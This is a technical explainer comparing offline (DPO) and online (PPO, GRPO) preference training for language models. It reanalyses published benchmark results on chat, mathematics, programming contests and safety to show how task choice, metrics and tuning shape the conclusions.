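# How task type and evaluation metric affect comparisons of offline and online preference training

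## What offline and online training are, and how they are compared

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers first train the model to predict text, then usually fine-tune it on written examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The result is the starting model, which can already follow instructions. Preference training then adjusts this model using judgements that one response is better than another, or scores for single responses. This stage gives chat assistants much of their helpfulness and caution, and developers now use it for mathematics and programming too.

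An offline method trains on a fixed set of responses collected before training starts. An online method has the model write new responses throughout training and learns from their scores. Offline training is simpler and cheaper to run. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether it produces worse models, and their answers have varied with the task and with how they scored the results.

### Rewards and the KL penalty

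The most common form of preference data is a pair of responses to a prompt $x$. An annotator, either a person or another language model, marks one response as preferred, $y_w$, and the other as rejected, $y_l$. To turn these choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring $y_w$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Here $r$ is a response's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Developers fit a reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The reward model can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

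Some tasks don't need a reward model. A program can compare the final answer to a math problem with a reference answer, or run code against tests, and return a reward of 1 or 0, called a verifiable reward.

Either kind of reward enters the same objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The model in training is $\pi$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on responses close to those it was fitted on, and a model trained without the penalty may produce only a few high-scoring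 answers. The first reason is much weaker when a checker supplies the reward. Two recent recipes for reasoning, *AgentMath* (2025) and *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), omit the penalty to encourage exploration.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues started from the known solution of this objective. The best model multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Run backwards, the formula assigns a reward to any model: $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the model itself:

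$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Each update in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) raises the likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. DPO requires no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

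The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. With $\beta=0.1$, if the log-probability of the preferred response rises by 2 and that of the rejected one falls by 3, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.47. It drops by the same amount if the preferred response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 6. In the second case, probability has moved to responses outside the pair, which do not appear in the loss.

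*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this point with a toy example. There are three possible responses, and the reference model splits its probability evenly between the first two. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response is preferred to the second. Any model that gives the second response probability zero minimises the DPO loss, even if it gives 0.1 to the first response and 0.9 to the third. The KL-penalised objective rules that model out because the reference model never produces the third response. A real language model gives no response a probability of exactly zero, so the example shows only that the two objectives can have different solutions.

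### PPO and GRPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) optimizes the objective by having the current model answer a batch of prompts and training it on the reward model's scores. A separate value model estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the text. A token's advantage is roughly how much better the outcome was than the value model predicted. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also clips the update, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved a set fraction from its old value. PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward token by token. It keeps four models in memory at once, compared with two for DPO, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

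Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does away with the value model. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses (64 in the original work), and the rest of the group serves as the yardstick:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and a checker accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing, so *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one correct and one wrong solution. GRPO retains PPO's clipping and, in its original form, adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of the reward.

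### The scale between offline and online

DPO was designed as an offline method and PPO as an online one, but the DPO loss does not require old data. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, therefore treat offline and online training as two ends of a scale. Their system keeps two copies of the model, a generator that produces responses and a second copy that is trained on them. It copies the trained weights to the generator every $s$ training steps. At $s=1$, the responses always come from the latest model, which is online training. At $s=\infty$, the generator remains the starting model, which is offline training. Training with any value of $s$ in between is semi-online.

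Lanchantin and colleagues ran DPO at $s=\infty$, 100, 10 and 1 on mathematics and at $s=\infty$, 10, 5 and 1 on chat. Iterative DPO, an older practice in which developers generate a new dataset after each full pass over the prompts, corresponds to a large $s$. The same $s$ covers more passes when the dataset is smaller. The chat runs used 1,000 prompts in batches of 32, so $s=100$ would have meant about three passes between updates of the writer, and the researchers found that setting too unstable to use. A larger $s$ is more practical because the writer can produce all the responses for the interval between updates in parallel.

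Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, separate two distinctions that people often confuse. Training is offline if the data are fixed and online if new data keep arriving. Data are on-policy if the responses came from the model being trained and off-policy if they came from another source. Offline data can therefore be either. A dataset sampled from the starting model is on-policy at the first step and becomes less so as the model changes, while a dataset of answers scraped from a web forum is off-policy from the start. Rafailov and colleagues described sampling from the starting model as the standard procedure and reusing public datasets as the practical substitute. Later papers report results for both as "offline DPO".

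### Four differences in one comparison

The main result of a comparison between DPO and PPO usually reflects four differences at once: the source of the responses, the loss, the source of the reward, and the tuning effort.

*DeepSeekMath* provided an early test that isolated the effect of where the responses come from. It compared two versions of rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on sampled solutions with correct final answers. One version sampled from the starting model and the other from the current model. The two performed similarly early in training, but the online version did better later. This pattern would be expected if the origin of the responses matters, since the two sources are nearly identical at first. The evidence is narrow because it comes from a 1.3-billion-parameter model tested on two mathematics benchmarks.

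One way to isolate the effect of the loss is to compare online DPO with GRPO. Lanchantin and colleagues compared the two using the same prompts and answer checker, but other settings differed. The KL coefficient was 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO, and only the DPO runs updated the reference model during training.

The source of the reward is harder to hold constant. DPO learns directly from preference labels, while PPO learns from a reward model trained on those labels. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods using the same labelled data, which is a stricter control than most, but PPO still used a reward model to score newly generated responses. PPO can also train on prompts that have no labels. Its results therefore always depend on the particular reward model and set of prompts used.

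A method's score partly reflects how much work its testers put into tuning it, so tuning can favour either side of a comparison. Rafailov and colleagues presented DPO as needing almost no tuning, and reported that it matched or beat PPO on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues replied, in effect, that others had set PPO up badly. Their PPO needed normalised advantages, large batches and a reference model that slowly follows the trained one, and with these it beat DPO in every experiment they ran. Lanchantin and colleagues saw DPO runs diverge without warning until they raised a stability constant in the optimiser.

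| Comparison | Responses | Loss | Source of reward | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues: DPO against PPO | Fixed dataset against fresh samples | Different | Labels against a reward model trained on them | Different |
| Lanchantin and colleagues: offline against online DPO, chat | Starting model against current model | Same | Same reward model | Same |
| Lanchantin and colleagues: online DPO against GRPO, mathematics | Current model in both | Different | Same checker | Different KL coefficient and reference model |

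### Three families of metric

Open-ended chat prompts have no single correct answer, so researchers commonly use an LLM to judge the responses. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the judge compares the trained model's response to each prompt with a baseline's and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the trained model's response is picked. Judges tend to favour longer responses, so AlpacaEval 2 offers a length-controlled win rate. Win rates depend on the judge as well as the model. In the chat runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, the online DPO model had a length-controlled win rate of 83.1% with GPT-4-1106 as the judge and 60.1% with GPT-4o. The offline model had win rates of 53.2% and 38.3%. The online model led under both judges, but its lead was 30 percentage points with GPT-4-1106 and 22 with GPT-4o.

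The second family of evaluations checks whether answers are correct. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems and MATH contains competition problems; for both, a program compares the model's final answer with the reference. For code, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ run the submitted function against unit tests. The score is the share of correct answers, sometimes with several attempts allowed. A small difficulty is that the checker must accept 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. Another is that it gives full marks to a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

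Safety tests make up the third. ToxiGen uses prompts that tend to draw out toxic text about particular groups, and a classifier measures how often the model produces it. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that only look dangerous, and counts how often the model complies with the first kind or refuses the second. The harmless requests are necessary because a model that refused everything would make no mistakes on the harmful ones.

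These families do not correspond exactly to types of task. Ivison and colleagues group IFEval with AlpacaEval under instruction following, yet IFEval uses a program to check whether a response obeyed instructions such as a word limit. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard also contain some mathematics and code. How closely the training reward matches the evaluation metric varies too. In the mathematics runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, training and testing both rewarded a correct final answer, while in their chat runs a reward model guided the training and a different model judged the results. When a study gets different results on chat and mathematics, the task, the metric and the match between reward and metric have therefore all changed.

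The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of offline and online training. A Google DeepMind study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), found that models trained offline were better than models trained online at telling which of two responses people prefer, but worse at writing good responses.

### The reported pattern, and what parity means

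The usual summary is that offline methods match online ones on chat but fall behind on reasoning, code and safety. Its best-known source is a comparison by Ivison and colleagues, in which PPO (online) beat DPO (offline) by 1.3 points on reasoning, 2.9 on coding and 2.3 on safety, but only 0.1 on instruction following, averaged over five preference datasets.

Three results give reason to test this claim. In the same experiments, PPO led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, the judge-scored benchmark on which the summary implies a tie. Lanchantin and colleagues found a far larger online gain on chat than on mathematics. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found the reverse of the expected order. With the same external reward model, offline DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of it.

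Saying that two methods "match", or reach parity, on a given metric can mean either that the difference is too small to matter or that it is too small to distinguish from noise. In the second case, the experiment may simply have been too small or too noisy to detect a difference. To show that any difference is too small to matter, a researcher has to decide in advance the largest gap that would not matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

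PPO's average lead of 0.1 points on instruction following is an example of the weaker finding. Its lead over DPO on the five datasets was +0.7, −1.1, +0.4, −1.0 and +1.6. Treating the datasets as a sample gives a 95% interval for the average of about −1.3 to +1.6. These results therefore do not rule out a true PPO advantage on chat as large as the 1.3 points reported for reasoning.

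## DPO and PPO on the same data, scored on eleven benchmarks

The 0.1-point difference on instruction following is one of six category averages that Ivison and colleagues reported in June 2024. Each average covers five pairs of models and up to three benchmarks. Several depend heavily on one dataset or one benchmark, so the pattern looks different when the results are separated by dataset and benchmark.

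### The experiment

All the models began as Tulu 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 that had already gone through SFT. The researchers trained it with DPO and with PPO on each of five preference datasets. StackExchange takes its preferences from votes on forum answers. In Chatbot Arena, volunteers compared the answers of two chatbots. HH-RLHF is an older Anthropic dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. Nectar and UltraFeedback are synthetic, meaning language models supplied the judgements. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each response on several aspects, and the average of those scores determined the preferred response.

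The researchers trained DPO on the comparisons for three passes. For PPO, they fitted a 13B reward model to the same comparisons and then trained for one pass over the same prompts. They cut the three largest datasets to the size of UltraFeedback, 60,908 comparisons, because PPO took a lot of compute. Chatbot Arena had only 20,465.

The eleven benchmarks fall into six categories:

| Category | Benchmarks | Scoring |
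|---|---|---|
| Factuality | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | Correct option |
| Reasoning | GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | Correct final answer |
| Coding | HumanEval+, MBPP+ | At least one of ten programs passes the tests |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) | Two trained classifiers |
| Safety | ToxiGen, XSTest | Toxicity classifier; GPT-4 identifies refusals |
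| Instruction following | AlpacaEval 1, AlpacaEval 2, IFEval | LLM judge for the first two; rules for IFEval |

The overall score is the average of the six categories, so TruthfulQA alone counts as much as the three instruction-following benchmarks together.

### The averages by dataset

Subtracting each DPO score from the matching PPO score gives the following differences, in points:

| Dataset | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Overall |
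|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | −0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | −0.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | −0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| Average | −0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

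The averages agree with the published averages. In the abstract of their October 2024 revision, Ivison and colleagues report that PPO outperforms DPO by up to 2.5 points in math and 1.2 in general domains. Both figures match the UltraFeedback runs, where GSM8K rose from 50.5 with DPO to 53.0 with PPO and the overall score rose from 61.0 to 62.2.

The safety gain comes entirely from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points behind on average. The starting model had scored 91.8, so both methods made the model much less safe when trained on the Arena data, though the drop with PPO was about half that with DPO. Ivison and colleagues suspected that the Arena's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic responses. If so, the 12-point gap shows how closely each method followed bad labels, and is poor evidence that online training makes a model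 safer when the labels are sound. PPO's overall lead on Chatbot Arena also depends on safety, since PPO was 0.9 points behind across the other five categories.

Most of PPO's lead on reasoning comes from one dataset, Nectar, which contributes 5.4 of the 6.5 points summed across the five datasets. Without Nectar, PPO's average lead is 0.3 points on reasoning and 0.4 on instruction following, so the contrast between the two disappears.

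Coding is the only category in which PPO led on all five datasets, and its lead is still 2.0 points without Nectar. The starting model scored 45.1 on coding, while the PPO models averaged 46.4 and the DPO models 43.5, so more than half of the gap between PPO and DPO comes from DPO lowering the score. DPO lowered it most on Nectar, by 6.1 points, and on StackExchange, by 2.7.

Some of that loss may come from the coding metric, pass@10, which counts a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works. Ten attempts help a model much less if it writes nearly the same program each time. DPO may have made the model worse at programming or only made its attempts more alike. Single-attempt scores would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison used only pass@10.

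PPO scored lower than DPO in truthfulness on four datasets, and by 2.5 points on average, which the usual summary leaves out. This deficit is larger than PPO's gain in reasoning or safety. The difference is again largest on Nectar, where DPO raised truthfulness 11.5 points above the starting model but lowered coding by 6.1, while PPO raised them by only 3.5 and 0.5. DPO seems to have changed the model more, possibly because it trained for three passes instead of one or was less strongly regularized towards the starting model. Neither cause has much to do with where the responses came from. Comparing the two models at equal KL divergence from the starting model would test whether the size of the change explains the difference in scores.

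### The tie on instruction following

PPO's 3.4-point lead on AlpacaEval 2 has to fit into a category whose average difference is only 0.12 points before rounding. The category contains three benchmarks, so their differences must add up to about 0.36:

$$\Delta_{\text{AlpacaEval 1}}+3.4+\Delta_{\text{IFEval}}\approx 0.36$$

AlpacaEval 1 and IFEval together must have fallen by about 3.0 points. Ivison and colleagues said that PPO models tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1 as well. If that holds for the average, IFEval alone fell by at least 3.0 points. This is an inference, since the paper does not list IFEval scores for the two methods side by side. It would mean that the tie on "chat" combines a gain in scores from an LLM judge with a loss in scores from a rule checker.

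The AlpacaEval 2 score was length-controlled, according to the appendix, and the starting model's scores confirm this. The Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 PPO 13B* lists that model's scores as 78.9 on AlpacaEval 1, 43.4 on IFEval and 10.4 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. These average 44.2, which matches the published category score. An appendix on reward models lists a different AlpacaEval 2 score for the same model, 5.0, which would give an average of 42.4.

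PPO kept its lead on AlpacaEval 2 after the benchmark's length correction, but that correction may not have been enough. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the study, called the PPO models "extremely yappy" in *RLHF roundup*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, and cited them as a reason not to trust AlpacaEval scores blindly.

The model card also provides enough detail to break down the category scores for the UltraFeedback runs. In the table below, the two rows marked "derived" come from subtracting known benchmark scores from the category totals, except in the first column, where the scores were published. Rounding could change the derived values by a few tenths.

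| UltraFeedback | Starting model | DPO | PPO, 13B reward model | PPO, 70B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 10.4 | 16.0 | 26.1 | 26.7 |
| AlpacaEval 1 plus IFEval (derived) | 122.3 | 142.4 | 137.1 | 140.7 |
| GSM8K | 46.0 | 50.5 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (derived) | 49.5 | 51.3 | 51.0 | 49.8 |
| Overall | 56.8 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 62.8 |

In the best pair of runs, which used UltraFeedback and the same 13B reward model as the main comparison, PPO led DPO by 10.1 points on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. UltraFeedback accounts for more than half of PPO's 3.4-point average lead on that benchmark, and the lead on the other four training datasets averages 1.7 points. Lambert's (2024) talk on the study, *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO*, listed AlpacaEval 2 as the benchmark that improved most when the team switched from DPO to PPO on UltraFeedback.

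After training on UltraFeedback, the combined score on AlpacaEval 1 and IFEval was 5.3 points lower with PPO than with DPO. PPO's average deficit on the other four datasets was about 2.5 points, so the loss was not confined to one run. PPO on UltraFeedback still raised the combined score well above the starting model's.

Longer PPO training can raise the judge's scores while lowering the rule checker's. Ivison and colleagues continued PPO with the 70B reward model for three passes over the UltraFeedback prompts. AlpacaEval 2, which uses the judge, kept improving. IFEval, which uses the rule checker, peaked after about 500 steps, roughly half a pass, and then declined. GSM8K peaked at the end of the first pass. The models in the main comparison were trained for one pass, so if their scores followed the same course, IFEval was already falling and AlpacaEval 2 was still rising when training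 stopped.

The KL penalty had a similar effect. When the researchers weakened it, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose to its highest value while the GSM8K score dropped. They attributed this to the match between reward and metric, because the reward model had learned from GPT-4's preferences and GPT-4 also judged AlpacaEval. DPO learned from the same preferences, so the match alone does not explain why PPO gained more. But PPO can keep raising the reward on its own new responses, and how far it goes depends on the penalty and the length of training. A 0.1-point difference in the category average is partly a result of those two choices.

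### Grade-school math and the larger reward model

The "reasoning" gain on UltraFeedback was also limited to grade-school math word problems. PPO with the 13B reward model scored 2.5 points higher than DPO on GSM8K, which consists of such problems, but about 0.3 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard.

Ivison and colleagues next tested whether a better reward model would help PPO more. They trained a 70B reward model on the same UltraFeedback comparisons and first tried it without training the language model further. The starting model generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected one. This raised the average over the tested benchmarks by 5.8 points with the 13B reward model and by 10.3 points with the 70B reward model.

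Most of that advantage disappeared when the reward models were used in PPO. GSM8K rose from 53.0 to 58.0, but the overall score rose only from 62.2 to 62.8, partly because GSM8K is half of one of six categories, so a 5-point rise adds only 0.4 to the total. BIG-Bench Hard, the other half of that category, fell by about 1.2 points. Factuality and coding also fell slightly, while truthfulness and instruction following rose. The two runs also used different KL coefficients, 0.05 with the 13B reward model and 0.0325 with the 70B one, because each worked best at a different value.

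The best reward model also depended on the metric. With a 70B reward model trained on a wider mixture of datasets, PPO scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, the highest result among the four reward models tested. With the same reward model, it scored 51.5 on GSM8K and 61.8 overall, ranking third on both. The 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone gave the highest GSM8K score.

The 5-point gain on GSM8K comes from a better reward, and it's not clear how much of it requires online training. When the 70B reward model picked the best of 16 responses from the starting model, GSM8K accuracy was 67.0, compared with 58.0 for PPO. Picking from 16 responses takes far more compute at test time, so the two methods aren't direct alternatives. But the result shows that the starting model could already write correct solutions to many of these problems, and that the reward model could identify them. A developer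 could collect such solutions once, pair them with worse ones and train on the pairs with DPO. This would give the offline method the same improved reward, but the study did not include such a run.

The researchers also tried PPO on unlabelled prompts chosen for particular tasks, which helped when the prompts closely resembled the test. With prompts from GSM8K's own training set and a 70B reward model, the best model reached 62% on GSM8K, 16 points above the starting model. When they instead added unlabelled math and code prompts to the general UltraFeedback set and used the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, coding rose by 1.1 points, but GSM8K fell from 58.0 to 56.5 and the overall score from 62.8 to 62.4.

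### Did PPO improve reasoning or change its format?

Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to work through math or reasoning problems in steps (chain-of-thought reasoning), even when the prompt contained no examples of it. They suggested that this might explain the reasoning gain.

If so, PPO may have made the model more likely to use an ability it already had, rather than giving it a new one. Asking a DPO model to show its steps might then close much of the gap. PPO's lead should also be largest when nothing in the prompt calls for steps.

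However, the GSM8K prompt already contained eight worked examples, and the BIG-Bench Hard prompts each contained three, so DPO models also had a strong cue to reason in steps. A greater tendency to do so unprompted cannot by itself explain a higher score for PPO. PPO would have to improve the steps, or DPO would have to make the model less likely to follow the examples.

The scoring rules may also explain the UltraFeedback scores. The GSM8K scorer takes the last number in the response as the answer, whatever the format. The BIG-Bench Hard scorer looks for the phrase "So the answer is" and treats the entire response as the answer if the phrase is missing. A model that reasons at length in its own style could therefore gain on GSM8K and lose on BIG-Bench Hard, which seems to match those scores. This is speculative, but counting how often each model used the phrase would easily test it.

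### Data, tuning and stale responses

The dataset affected scores more than the method did. DPO's overall score ranged from 54.7 when trained on Chatbot Arena to 61.0 when trained on UltraFeedback, a difference of 6.3 points, while switching from DPO to PPO added 0.7 points on average.

The amount of data could even reverse the result. Ivison and colleagues also ran DPO on the larger versions of the three datasets they had cut down:

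| Dataset | DPO, 60,908 comparisons | PPO, 60,908 comparisons | DPO, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 57.8 (500,000) |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 58.1 (158,530) |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 59.2 (180,099) |

In all three cases, DPO with more labels scored higher overall than PPO with fewer. PPO might have improved with more data too, but using equal numbers of labels is only one way to make the comparison fair, and it favors PPO, which takes longer to run. On UltraFeedback, a PPO run took three days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model, while a DPO run took nine hours. The last column may be more relevant for a developer with plenty of labels and limited compute. On StackExchange, the extra data raised DPO's truthfulness score from 56.2 to 67.4 but lowered its coding score from 42.4 to 39.6.

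Tuning may also have contributed to the differences between tasks. The researchers chose the settings for both methods in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, then used them on all five datasets. On the two tuning datasets, PPO led by about 1 point on both reasoning and instruction following and by a little under 2 on coding, and was slightly behind on safety. Its large leads on reasoning, coding and safety all come from the other three datasets. PPO may work better than DPO with settings chosen on other data, which would be a practical advantage but not the same as being better at reasoning. The evidence for this is limited, since it comes from comparing only two datasets with three.

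Another experiment kept PPO but varied how old the responses were when the model trained on them. Normally the model answered 64 prompts and then made one update. In the variant, it answered 512 prompts and then made eight updates, so the later updates used slightly old responses, a mild form of semi-online training. This cut training time from 60 hours to 12 and lowered the overall score from 61.7 to 61.1. Sampling four responses per prompt, with smaller batches of 256 prompts, raised the score to 61.4.

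That 0.6-point drop is nearly as large as PPO's average lead over DPO, and Ivison and colleagues concluded that fully online generation was worth the extra computation. This conclusion calls for some caution because their baseline scored 61.7 here, while the UltraFeedback run in the main comparison, which they describe as the same set-up, scored 62.2. That 0.5-point difference is almost as large as the drop.

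The evidence also comes from a single family of models. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the team's early attempts at PPO had been less successful with other base models than with Llama 2. He had also heard privately that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5% on average, but his sources did not specify which benchmarks were averaged.

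## Programming contests: a case where offline training failed

Ivison and colleagues found that DPO trailed PPO on coding by 2.9 points on average. Two months earlier, in April 2024, Xu and colleagues had reported a far wider gap on programming contest problems, where their DPO model solved none. In the same paper, DPO came much closer to PPO on dialogue. The dialogue and code experiments also differed in their data, rewards and metrics, so the task may not be the only reason the gap varied.

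### Dialogue

For dialogue, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF. DPO used the dataset's own comparisons. In iterative DPO, the model generated new responses and a learned reward model labelled them. PPO used a reward model's scores. To evaluate the trained models, the researchers scored their responses with an OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training, and had GPT-4 and human judges compare responses.

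| | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant reward | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| GPT-4: wins, ties, losses against the dataset's preferred response | – | 55, 21, 24 | 55, 18, 27 | 57, 21, 22 |
| GPT-4: PPO's wins, ties, losses against this model | – | 42, 28, 30 | 36, 36, 28 | – |
| Human judges: PPO's wins, ties, losses against this model | – | 45, 26, 29 | 38, 29, 33 | – |

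The size of PPO's lead over DPO depends on the measure. PPO's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses was only 2 percentage points higher than DPO's. When the two were compared directly, PPO's win rate was 12 percentage points higher than its loss rate. PPO's gain over SFT on the OpenAssistant reward was more than twice DPO's.

GPT-4 compared responses to only 100 prompts. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie when its two verdicts disagreed. PPO's net lead was 12 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to +28, so the comparison doesn't establish that PPO is better or that the two methods perform equally well. Human judges also leaned towards PPO, though GPT-4 agreed with them on only 60% of the pairs.

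### Ten submissions from a thousand programs

The code experiments used problems that come with tests. CodeContests is a collection of hard problems from human competitions, and Xu and colleagues scored it with a measure called 10@1k. The model writes 1,000 programs for each problem. The few public tests in the problem statement filter these down to ten, which are then run on the hidden tests. A problem counts as solved if any of the ten passes. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) defines the general form, n@k, as the expectation that any of n solutions selected from k samples is correct.

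This is a forgiving measure. A model that writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of producing at least one, though the public tests must still pick it out. The results for Code Llama 34B were:

| 10@1k | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation set, 117 problems | 10.3% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 19.7% |
| Test set, 165 problems | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

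On the test set, PPO solved about 37 problems, the SFT model solved 25, and iterative DPO solved 5. The DPO model wrote 165,000 programs and solved no problems. Xu and colleagues observed that many of its outputs were meaningless snippets.

DPO training lowered the model's score from 15.2% to zero, destroying an ability the model already had. This result is a poor estimate of how far offline training falls behind when it works. An early enough DPO checkpoint would presumably have scored close to the starting model. The researchers kept the PPO checkpoint that did best on validation problems, but they stopped DPO after one pass over the data because its performance had deteriorated.

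APPS, another collection of programming problems, has introductory, interview and competition levels. Here Xu and colleagues ran iterative DPO but not DPO on a fixed dataset. The table gives pass@5 at the three levels, in that order:

| Code Llama | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30.0, 7.8, 2.8 | 20.9, 3.4, 1.3 | 29.4, 7.6, 2.4 |
| 13B | 33.7, 8.7, 3.6 | 33.0, 8.0, 2.8 | 36.4, 11.5, 4.6 |
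| 34B | 38.6, 10.1, 3.9 | 34.2, 9.3, 3.7 | 44.4, 18.0, 9.1 |

PPO beat iterative DPO in all nine combinations of model size and level. PPO was slightly worse than SFT at every level with the 7B model, but it beat SFT at 13B and did so by a larger margin at 34B. Iterative DPO was worse than SFT in all nine combinations, though by less than a point at each level with the 13B model.

### How tuning changed the scores

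Xu and colleagues also added their PPO improvements one at a time, on dialogue with the 7B model and on code with the 34B model:

| | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory, pass@5 | CodeContests, pass@10 | CodeContests, pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 0.9% | 12.0% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 6.8% | 15.4% |
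| + large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 5.1% | 19.6% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 6.8% | 21.4% |

On dialogue, untuned PPO achieved 94% of tuned PPO's improvement over SFT. On introductory APPS problems, untuned PPO scored less than half as high as the starting model, while tuned PPO scored 5.8 points above the starting model. With only the untuned results, a researcher measuring dialogue reward would have had little reason to keep tuning, and one measuring APPS scores would have concluded that PPO was harmful.

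Tuning PPO also reversed its ranking against iterative DPO, which scored 34.2% on the same introductory problems, about 16 points above untuned PPO and 10 below tuned PPO. The result therefore depends on how much work went into PPO as well as on the choice of method. The researchers used one learning rate for DPO throughout, but they swept the batch size and, on APPS with the 13B model, tried three values of $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. Average pass@5 stayed between 12.0% and 12.6% across those values. SFT averages about 12.7% when the three difficulty levels are weighted by their share of the test set, so changing $\beta$ did not lift DPO above SFT.

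The number of attempts can also change which method looks better. On CodeContests, untuned PPO did better than SFT with 10 attempts and worse with 1,000. The counts behind these results are small. The percentages match five of the 117 validation problems solved by PPO and one by SFT with 10 attempts, and nine by PPO and 14 by SFT with 1,000. One possible reason for the reversal is that PPO made the model more reliable on a few problems while narrowing the range of programs it would try.

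### The three-response example

To explain DPO's weakness, Xu and colleagues offered a theorem and the toy example described earlier, in which the reference model gives the third response, $y_3$, a probability of zero. Write $a$ and $b$ for the trained model's probabilities of the preferred response $y_1$ and the rejected response $y_2$. Their reference probabilities are equal and cancel, which leaves

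$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Only the ratio $b/a$ counts. With $\beta=0.1$, some possible models have these losses:

| $y_1$ (preferred) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (not in the data) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.589 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.489 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

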